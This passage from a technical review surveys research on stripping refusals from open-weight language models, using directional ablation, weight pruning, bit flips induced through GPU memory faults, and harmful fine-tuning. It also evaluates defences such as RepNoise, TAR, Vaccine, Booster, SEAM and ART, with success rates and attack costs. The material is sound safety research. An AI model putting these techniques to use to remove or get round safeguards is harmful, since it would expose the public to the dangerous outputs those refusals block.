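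A defender who thinks refusal depends on several directions might try to spread it more evenly among them. Young cites evidence from one 1B model that training on refusals with more varied openings makes removing a single direction less effective. But an attacker can also remove several directions, which damages the model a little more.

A provider running a model could also monitor whether it represents a request as harmful, instead of relying on it to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. However, a user with their own copy of the model could ignore that signal.

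### Pruning, bit flips and weight differences

Directional ablation can alter almost every number in a weight matrix, though it changes very little about what the matrix can do. Other edits leave most weights unchanged. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models by how much each mattered for refusing and for ordinary tasks. They then set to zero the roughly 3 per cent of weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. The share of harmful requests that the models answered without a refusal phrase rose from 0 to over 90 per cent, and the models kept most of their ability to do ordinary tasks.

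Wei and colleagues got a similar result by subtracting a low-rank matrix from each weight matrix, which removed about 2.5 per cent of the ranks. When they froze these critical parts to protect the model, fine-tuning still removed the refusals unless it changed the model only slightly. Fine-tuning seems able to create a way around the original mechanism.

Flipping individual bits is an even smaller edit. A computer stores each weight as a string of zeros and ones, usually 16 of them, and some of these bits set the scale of the number. Changing one such bit can turn −0.1094 into about −7,000. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) removed refusals from ten open-weight models by flipping between 5 and 25 bits, with success rates of 80 to 98 per cent. For comparison, a 7B model has about 112 billion bits. They also caused such flips through faults in the memory of a shared GPU,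 so an attacker can target a model that someone else is running.

Coalson and colleagues saw no suppression of the refusal signal in these models' activations, which suggests that a model can come to comply without losing its refusal direction. However, even a tiny change to a model can take a lot of computation to find. For a 7B model, the search for the bits took about nine days on one GPU, and would have taken about 177 days without their shortcuts.

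People can also share an altered model as the difference between its weights and the original's. Anyone with the original weights θ can add θ′ − θ to get the altered weights θ′. The small file from Volkov's attack on Llama 3 is such a difference.

### Why training steps are the wrong unit

Several definitions of tamper resistance measure an attacker's budget in steps of harmful fine-tuning. Directional ablation edits the weights by subtraction and requires no fine-tuning, so a model could withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and still lose its refusals this way. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that such edits work, to varying degrees, on models trained to resist fine-tuning.

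Counting arithmetic operations gives a fairer comparison. Suppose someone estimates a direction for an 8B model from 256 requests of 50 tokens each. The model only has to read these 12,800 tokens, at about two operations per weight for each, so

C ≈ 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 12,800 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

That is about a sixtieth of the computation in the previous section's hypothetical fine-tuning attack, and would take the same GPU two seconds. The subtraction adds almost no computation, but testing candidate directions and strengths takes much longer, so Young's searches ran for minutes. Even so, an estimate of attack cost can be far too high if it considers only fine-tuning. It can also be far too low if it counts only the weights or bits changed, since finding which 25 bits to change took nine days.

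## Why is so small a change enough?

Refusal training seems to change very little about a model, so an attacker has little to undo. Researchers disagree about what exactly it changes and why fine-tuning undoes it so quickly, and each explanation supports a different defence.

### The first few words of an answer

Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that the model's safety depends mostly on these openings. The base model gave harmful answers 69 per cent of the time, but only 2 per cent of the time when they forced each of its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned in pretraining that people who begin this way rarely go on to help. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe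 just by making such openings likely.

The probability of a whole answer shows why this is fragile. If x is the request and h a harmful answer made of the tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training that pushes the first factor close to zero makes the harmful answer rare, even if the second factor stays close to one.

To see where training had made a difference, Qi and colleagues ran both models through the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

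D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where v runs over all possible next tokens, and p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to v. D is zero when the two models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. The chat model also tended to continue a harmful answer that someone else had begun. Given the first five tokens, it produced harmful content 42 per cent of the time, and given 40 tokens, 57 per cent.

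Ordinary training methods explain this pattern fairly well. People who write sample answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Later rounds of training score only the model's own answers, and by then its answers to harmful requests already open with a refusal, so it gets almost no practice at stopping after it has started to help.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model most at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22 per cent after two steps, 76 per cent after four and 88 per cent after six.

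If the opening of a response is the weak point, protecting it should protect the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to fine-tuning that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. After fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent without the penalty. With the weak penalty on every token, the rate was 86.2 per cent, so the protection came from the stronger penalty on the opening. It also depended on raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Without that, the rate was 29 per cent.

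They also tried to make refusals deeper by training the chat model on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. When someone else had written the first 40 tokens of an answer, this training reduced harmful content from 57 to 4.5 per cent. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised harmful answers to 55 per cent, which is lower than 89 per cent but much higher than one would expect if shallow refusals were the whole problem. The training to deepen refusals was a short round of fine-tuning on a finished model, so training this way from the start might work better.

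Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, tested the explanation by splitting the chance of a harmful answer in two. If R means that the answer opens with a refusal, then

P(harm) = P(harm | R) × P(R) + P(harm | not R) × P(not R).

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 87 per cent of harmful requests when its response did not open with a refusal, and to less than 4 per cent when it did. Its safety therefore depended almost entirely on the opening. Two known attacks that train only on harmless examples made these opening refusals rarer but barely changed either figure. A simple defence is to have the original model write the first 15 tokens and the fine-tuned model write the rest. This cut the attacks' success rates from 37–73 per cent to 10–17 per cent.

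They then designed an attack that leaves the opening refusal in place and changes what follows it, again using training examples that a moderation filter mostly judged harmless. P(harm | R) rose to 65 per cent, and the attack succeeded 29 to 60 per cent of the time despite the defence. Training on 5,000 openly harmful examples also raised P(harm | R), to 78 per cent. This second result matters more for the explanation because it shows that ordinary harmful fine-tuning can change much more than the opening. It seems likely that the first few steps mostly change the opening and that longer training reaches the rest of the answer.

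A model may still recognize harm deep into its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers and examined the model's activations at that point. The further the answer had gone, the easier it was to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The model may therefore have the information it needs to stop, but that information has too little influence on the next token. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples increases this influence, suppressing unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. This made the models more robust when an attacker supplied the start of the answer, an attack that is easier to resist than fine-tuning.

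### Abilities that take few bits to call up

A refusal opening can only be the main barrier if a harmful answer is ready behind it. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it usually is: models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches them which ones to use. The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined its terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as

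C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ on T.

A model that needs only a short program already contains most of what the task requires.

No method can compute this length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many working programs and kept the shortest for each score. Each program's length is therefore an upper limit, since a shorter program may exist. Some programs put instructions or worked examples in the prompt, some fine-tune the model on examples stored in the program, and some contain the weight changes produced by LoRA training.

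The length of a program includes its script and any text or weights stored with it, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. The model compresses the stored text, so a token it predicts with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one in eight takes three bits, and a very predictable one takes almost none. Stored LoRA weights take 16 bits each in the standard version, so the 65,536 numbers in B and A for the earlier 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would take up about 131 kilobytes.

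All the tasks were harmless. The main ones were school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following checkable instructions such as writing only in lower case. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 3 and 30 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72 per cent. Getting the best score the researchers could reach took much larger programs. Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instructions, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes for mathematics.

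Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, changed this drastically. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly improved the finished assistants' scores. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as less than a kilobyte. Part of the drop may be due to the developers including training material for the mathematics and instruction tests in post-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured no harmful task, so applying their result to refusals is an inference. If post-training makes dangerous knowledge as easy to call up as school mathematics, then the abilities behind a refusal are ready for use, and an attacker has to add very little information to get past it. Any defence that leaves those abilities in place should then be easy to remove. That fits the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models withstood far more fine-tuning when dangerous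 material had been kept out of pretraining.

However, a short program can be hard to find, as the long search for a few bit flips showed. So task complexity explains why a small change can be enough, but not why ordinary fine-tuning finds one within a few steps.

### The safety basin

Most small changes to the weights do nothing to refusals. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, picked random directions d, scaled each one so that its length in every layer matched the length of that layer's weights, and tested the models

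θ + αd

for values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. An α of 0.1 thus changes each layer by a tenth of its length. In four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the share of 80 harmful prompts that the model answered stayed about the same while α was small, and then rose almost vertically. They call the flat region the safety basin. Ordinary abilities had no such cliff and declined more gradually. In the Llama 2 model, answers were still fluent after refusals had failed, except at the largest values of α.

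They summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = the average of 100 − S(θ + αd), over sampled models with S below 100,

where S is the percentage of harmful prompts answered, α is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the final score averages three random directions. Suppose four sampled models answer 0, 10, 50 and 100 per cent of the prompts. The last one drops out, and the score is the average of 100, 90 and 50, which is 80. Because models that answer everything drop out, the score mostly reflects the depth of the basin and says less about its width.

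Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a way to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning, but their evidence is weak. They fine-tuned two models. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 on VISAGE, and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3 in one table and 77.4 in another. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama answered 85 per cent of 520 harmful prompts and Vicuna answered 89 per cent. The model with the higher score did answer fewer harmful prompts, but with only two models that could be chance, and the difference was small.

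A random change to a model's weights is a poor approximation of an attack, because in a space with billions of dimensions it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the few directions that weaken refusals. Fine-tuning follows the gradient, so it moves the weights along those directions from the first step. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples for five passes, each pass moved it further from its starting point until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing.

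Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, found that the basin has very different widths in different directions. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to get what they call the alignment direction. Refusals survived large changes along that direction but only small ones along the directions that harmful fine-tuning takes. Their defence adds a penalty to fine-tuning,

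L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²,

where L_task is the usual training error, ΔW is the change to the weights, C⊥ picks out the part of it at right angles to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 17.6 to 4.0 per cent. Accuracy on the harmless task was 84.3 per cent with or without it.

### Do refusals have their own part of the weights?

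The penalty in *AsFT* relies on the idea that the difference between the base and chat models' weights reflects something specific to safety. If it does, a defender could lock that part of the weights and let users train the rest. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights.

They broke the difference between each base model and its chat model into directions, ranked by how much of the difference each accounted for. Then they fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the change that lay within the top directions. The top directions made both kinds of training more effective than random directions did, which suggests that they are not specific to safety. Any change along them seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

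They also fine-tuned models on four parts mathematics to one part harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay within the top directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Compared with removing random directions, removing the top ones hurt mathematics more and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The same experiments on models that had been through only safety training showed the same pattern.

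Perhaps the safety directions are simply somewhere else. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different weight changes overlap:

overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w),

where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are the main directions of the two changes, and kᵥ and k_w count them. The result is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push refusals in opposite directions, so they should overlap most if refusals have a region of their own. In the chat models, harmful fine-tuning overlapped most with mathematics training. The model's activations gave no better support, since two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with harmless ones.

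These results conflict less than they seem to with the evidence that removing one direction from a model's activations disables refusal, and with Wei and colleagues' finding that a small share of the weights is critical for it. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that account for most of the weight change or activity, and a single direction that controls refusal need not be among them. They also tested only linear subspaces, so refusals could still be separable in a nonlinear way.

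Even if a model needs certain weights to refuse, fine-tuning may be able to undo refusal by changing others, which would explain why freezing the necessary weights gave so little protection. Locking part of a model is therefore a weak defence even if researchers have found the right part.

It is still unclear why the penalty in *AsFT* worked. The paper reports that harmful changes are almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random changes. But both numbers are close to zero, as one would expect for almost any two directions in so large a space. The penalty may work partly by limiting how far the weights move overall, which would slow harmful training even if the alignment direction had no special connection with safety.

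### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that a model behaves like a stretched spring, a property they call elasticity. Pretraining uses vastly more text than refusal training, and almost any further training lets the model return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

Their argument treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, they derive that the fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

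|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂,

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much further the model's predictions have moved from it. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the refusal data, the fit to the refusal data worsens about 10,000 times as much. The derivation assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a power law, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness.

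In one experiment, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones (going back) and earlier versions on the answers of later ones (going forwards). Going back produced a lower training error in every comparison, across three base models and three datasets. Some gaps were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were negligible, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327.

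In another experiment, they trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The same thing happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (the sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining.

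This is hard to interpret because a model may become unsafe quickly by learning directly from the unsafe examples, not because anything pulls it back towards pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning is a cleaner test, since such a pull should appear whatever the new examples contain. Early reports of refusals eroding by accident fit this prediction, but Wang and colleagues found almost no erosion in more recent models, which does not fit it.

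If the elasticity account is right, more refusal training of the usual kind won't make refusals last and might make them collapse faster. A developer would have to change the behavior the model returns to, so Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, though they consider it expensive.

### Which explanations fit together

The explanations that refusals are shallow and that the abilities they block are easy to call up fit together well, because the first is about the refusals and the second is about the abilities. The safety basin is compatible with every other explanation, since it describes where refusals hold but not why. The claim that refusals occupy a fully separable region is the weakest of the five. A more modest version, that a few weights or directions are necessary for refusing, is compatible with the rest.

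Elasticity and the shallow-refusal account differ on whether better refusal training can help. Harmful fine-tuning removed fewer refusals from the deepened Llama 2 model than from the original, which favours the shallow-refusal account. But that experiment changed the kind of refusal training as well as the amount, so it isn't a direct test of elasticity.

Comparing models of different sizes could also help to tell the explanations apart. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that larger models should be harder to corrupt. Elasticity implies instead that larger models should revert faster. The two larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested were no harder to corrupt than 8B ones. A wider basin may therefore not protect a model from fine-tuning, but this is too little evidence to confirm elasticity.

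The explanations also lead to defences that suit different developers. Guarding the first few tokens or penalising certain directions requires control over the fine-tuning, which developers have when they host it themselves. Developers of open-weight models have to choose between making refusals harder to train away and leaving out the dangerous ability.

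## Can training make refusals survive fine-tuning?

Training can make refusals survive weak fine-tuning attacks, but no published method has made them survive a determined one. The developer applies such training before release, so that later harmful fine-tuning makes little progress or spoils the model. Papers that propose these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues find that under outside testing the best ones last only several hundred steps. (A step usually covers several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks.)

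### Scrambling what a harmful answer needs

Ordinary refusal training leaves most of the abilities behind a harmful answer intact, and *Representation Noising* tries to remove them. The paper's method, RepNoise, trains the model until its activations for harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave an attacker's fine-tuning little to build on. Training minimises

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful.

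L_harmless is the prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low protects the model's ordinary abilities. L_noise measures, layer by layer, how far the activations for harmful text are from random numbers. L_harmful is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training pushes up because the term has a minus sign. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

RepNoise needs its noise term, which spread the changes through the whole model. Without it, training mainly changed the last layers, and the defence withstood only the weakest attack. RepNoise also gave no protection when the first ten layers were kept fixed during training.

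The main test of RepNoise used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scored 0.05 on a harm scale from 0 to 1 before the attacks. After fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise scored between 0.08 and 0.13. The defence lowered the MMLU score only from 46 to 45 per cent, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. A model given extra refusal training instead of RepNoise scored at least 0.74 after every attack. This fits Ji and colleagues' prediction that more of the usual refusal training won't make refusals last.

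The paper also reports that RepNoise can fail when fine-tuning uses a higher learning rate, more data, or harmful questions from a different collection than the one used in the defence.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the defense could fail even under the original attacks. They used the released model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. The original code had kept the examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. The published scores fell within the range of results from five shuffled runs, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

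The worst run matters more than the average because an attacker can simply try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A defence that stops four runs in five (p = 0.2) has a 67 per cent chance of failing at least once in five runs and an 89 per cent chance in ten.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, include simulated attacks in the training itself. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), extends the idea of task blocking by Henderson and colleagues to much larger models. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard, which need not be durable, and repeats these steps:

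1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become at several points along the way.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would have made it less harmful, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. In the same update, correct the original weights to preserve ordinary abilities, then discard the copy.

Written as one objective, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

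λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over simulated attacks, L_TR measures harm after an attack, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. L_retain combines the prediction error on harmless text with a penalty for moving the activations on that text away from their starting values. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect a copy 64 steps later would take too much computation, so step 3 is an approximation that treats the copy's gradient as if it were the original's.

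The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded a high prediction error for the attacker. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up during the attacker's first few steps and then fell back. For dangerous knowledge they therefore rewarded high entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability that the attacked copy gives to the next token v. Entropy is highest when the copy considers every token equally likely, which means that it has no idea how the text continues. This kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, L_TR instead rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

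The main results concern knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The TAR version scored 28.1 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It averaged 35.2 per cent across 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. Models treated with four other methods averaged between 61 and 66 per cent across the same attacks. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

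TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary Llama model. The defence also lowered the model's conversational quality rating from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR mainly protects against attacks similar to those simulated during its training. A two-stage attack brought an early version's biology score back up to 58.7 per cent. Adding a short version of that attack to the training reduced the score after the full attack to 29.7 per cent. A defender can therefore patch TAR against an attack, but has to anticipate it before releasing the model. The final version was still less reliable against LoRA-type training and some learning rates that its training had not covered.

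The first release of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its attacks on the released biology model, five times each, and found that changing the random seed alone could break the defence. Across RepNoise and TAR, they list three other minor changes that could greatly alter the results: running the same attack with a different program, slightly adjusting the training settings, and changing the prompt template in the test.

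Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They found that a software library was overriding their random seeds, so their test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed this, the outcome at 1,000 steps did depend on the order, but the protection held for 500 steps against nearly all attacks, whatever the order. They also found hazardous material in the supposedly harmless training text, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts. Retraining on cleaned text fixed this. In the revised abstract, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

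That claim is narrower and better supported, but the new figures are averages over three runs, so we can learn little from them about what a persistent attacker could achieve. Qi and colleagues recommend stating such limits explicitly, as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the whole course in one number, while most tests compare only the start and the end. This kind of test could show when protection like TAR's starts to fail.

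### Training against the disturbance

Vaccine and Booster are milder defences suited to hosted fine-tuning, where a customer might mix a few harmful examples into otherwise ordinary data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods and combines them.

Vaccine assumes that harmful fine-tuning does its damage by shifting the model's activations. During refusal training, it finds the direction g in which a shift in the activations h would most increase the error on refusals. It then shifts them that way by a fixed amount ρ,

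h′ = h + ρ · g / ‖g‖,

and trains the model to refuse in spite of the shift. A larger ρ prepares the model for larger disturbances but makes the training harder.

Booster works on the weights. At each stage of training it simulates one small harmful step,

θ′ = θ − ε · g_h / ‖g_h‖,

where g_h is the gradient of the error on harmful answers and ε is the size of the step. It then penalises the progress that this step makes, which is the drop in error L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′). Suppose two models refuse equally well and both have an error of 4.0 on harmful answers. If the simulated step lowers the error to 3.0 in one model and 3.9 in the other, Booster favours the second. In practice, it adds an approximate gradient of the penalty to the gradient g_s from ordinary refusal training,

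g = g_s + λ(g_h − g_h′),

where g_h′ is the harmful gradient after the simulated step and λ is the strength of the penalty. Booster looks only one step ahead, whereas TAR follows the attacker for 64.

Neither method was designed to resist someone who trains a downloaded model on harmful examples alone. *Representation Noising* tested Vaccine against six such attacks. Vaccine reduced the harm score from 0.47 to 0.28 in the weakest attack but barely changed it in the other five.

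Akram and colleagues report that after an attack with mixed data, the model trained with their combined method, VaccineBooster, gave the least harmful answers, while the one trained with Booster alone refused most often, on five of ten prompts (50 per cent). With so few prompts and only one run of each version, the difference between the methods could easily be chance.

### Defended models under a full search

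The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues is the broadest outside test. They took five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as released by their developers, and searched for the best attack settings as they had for ordinary models. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

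This makes it hard to attribute even the modest gain to more durable refusals. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its own starting score on a test where guessing gives 0.10. The undefended model therefore had to stay above about 0.40, but the TAR model only had to stay above about 0.16. Even a successful attacker would have ended up with a poor model, as would anyone who downloaded the defended version for ordinary work.

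Another of the five, CRL, trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart. It lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL, so it may help against accidental loss of safeguards but not against attackers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights, using the default settings from the original papers. None withstood the attacks. TAR lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four defences, including Booster and CRL, left the scores of that Llama model and Qwen3-8B within 0.04 of the undefended scores. A variant of Vaccine and a method called CTRL nearly wiped out the Llama models' abilities, leaving them with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07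 to 0.09, but the average harm score still reached at least 0.70.

Default settings might not suit new models, so the researchers also searched for better settings for Booster and for a version of TAR. They tuned these defences against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2 per cent of the examples were harmful, and then searched again for the best attack on the defended models. Booster reduced the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. The TAR version reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After full-strength LoRA training on harmful examples, every defended model scored at least 0.82, whether or not its defence had been tuned.

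A weak attack of this kind resembles what happens when a customer slips a few harmful examples past a provider's checks, or when a developer uses a badly cleaned dataset. Tuned defences could help in those cases, but anyone with a copy of the weights can choose the full-strength attack.

### Making an attack damage the model

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang proposed in 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. In the terms of the attack cost defined earlier, it leaves the harm threshold within reach but aims to make the altered model fail the utility condition. Kuo and colleagues describe its central term as

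L_SD = cos( ∇L_harmful, ∇L_harmless ),

the cosine of the angle between the gradients for harmful and harmless text. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. Training pushes it down, so that a step towards harmful answers becomes a step away from ordinary competence. Two further terms raise the error on harmful answers and train the model to refuse.

Take a model with only two weights, a harmful gradient of (3, 4) and a harmless one of (−4, −3). Their cosine is −24/25, or −0.96. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by −0.01 × (3, 4) = (−0.03, −0.04). To a first approximation, the error on harmful answers changes by

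3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25,

and the error on harmless text by

(−4) × (−0.03) + (−3) × (−0.04) = +0.24.

The attacker's step reduces the model's ordinary ability almost as much as it increases compliance. If the harmless gradient had been (4, 3), the same step would have increased both.

The trap works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient. Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that don't use that gradient, directional ablation and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue.

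SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were tested on three sets of harmful requests. The SEAM model answered at most 2 per cent of them before any attack, and between 73 and 96 per cent after ablation. A single edit chosen in advance lowered its MMLU score only slightly, from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent. Across all the models and request sets, ablation raised the share of harmful requests answered from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

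The TAR results are less clear. After ablation, the attack success rate rose from 5 to 26 per cent on one set of requests and from 4 to 62 per cent on another. On the third, the TAR model answered 29 per cent of requests before any attack, compared with 7 per cent for the undefended model. The paper reports both 33 and 77 per cent as the result of the full search on this set. TAR also lowered the MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 per cent, so this model too was safer partly because it was less useful.

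These rates favour the attacker, because they count a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of each model answered it. With a single edit chosen in advance, the SEAM model answered 58, 84 and 8 per cent of the requests in the three sets. But ten edits chosen in advance were enough to reach, on average, 85 per cent of the full search's success rate.

Adding prefilling to ablation raised the success rate only a little on the 8B models, but more on smaller ones. On a 3B SEAM model, ablation alone succeeded 41 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent with prefilling. That would make sense if SEAM, like ordinary refusal training, mostly protects the opening of an answer.

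*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open-weight models, because users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with much less effort than fine-tuning takes.

### Adding ablation to the rehearsal

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), that does for directional ablation what TAR does for fine-tuning. At every training step, ART estimates a refusal direction for each layer and tries out the edit on each layer in turn. It keeps the edited version θ′ that is best at producing harmful answers. Then it updates the original weights θ to minimise

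−γ₁ · log L_harmful(θ′) + γ₂ · L_refusal(θ).

The first term raises the edited model's error on harmful answers, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. As in TAR, the gradient for the first term is computed at the edited weights and applied to the original ones.

On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART alone reduced the success rate of ablation from 93 to 49 per cent. It reduced the rate from 80 to 64 per cent when added to SEAM, and from 76 to 55 per cent when added to TAR. ART alone also made the model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none, but adding it to TAR reduced such refusals from 13.5 to 5 per cent.

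A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared several defences under both kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87 |
| Vaccine | 56.8 | 79 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78 |
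| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67 |

TAR helps most against fine-tuning and ART against ablation, the attack each simulates during training, and ART does nothing against fine-tuning. Vaccine lowers both attacks' success rates by about 20 points, while RepNoise mainly lowers the rate for ablation. SEAM makes little difference to either, though its fine-tuning figure doesn't show whether its trap works, because the trap is meant to damage the attacked model's other abilities. Combining TAR with ART gives some protection against both attacks, but ablation still succeeds on about 67 per cent of requests. Since an attacker can choose either method, the defences should be compared by the higher rate in each row. By that measure, TAR with ART does best, followed by ART alone at about 77 per cent.

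Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences that suppress harmful answers without removing the underlying knowledge will remain open to simple attacks. A defender could keep training the model against more attacks, but each one takes more computation, and the attacker can look for one the training left out.

### Defences that need the provider

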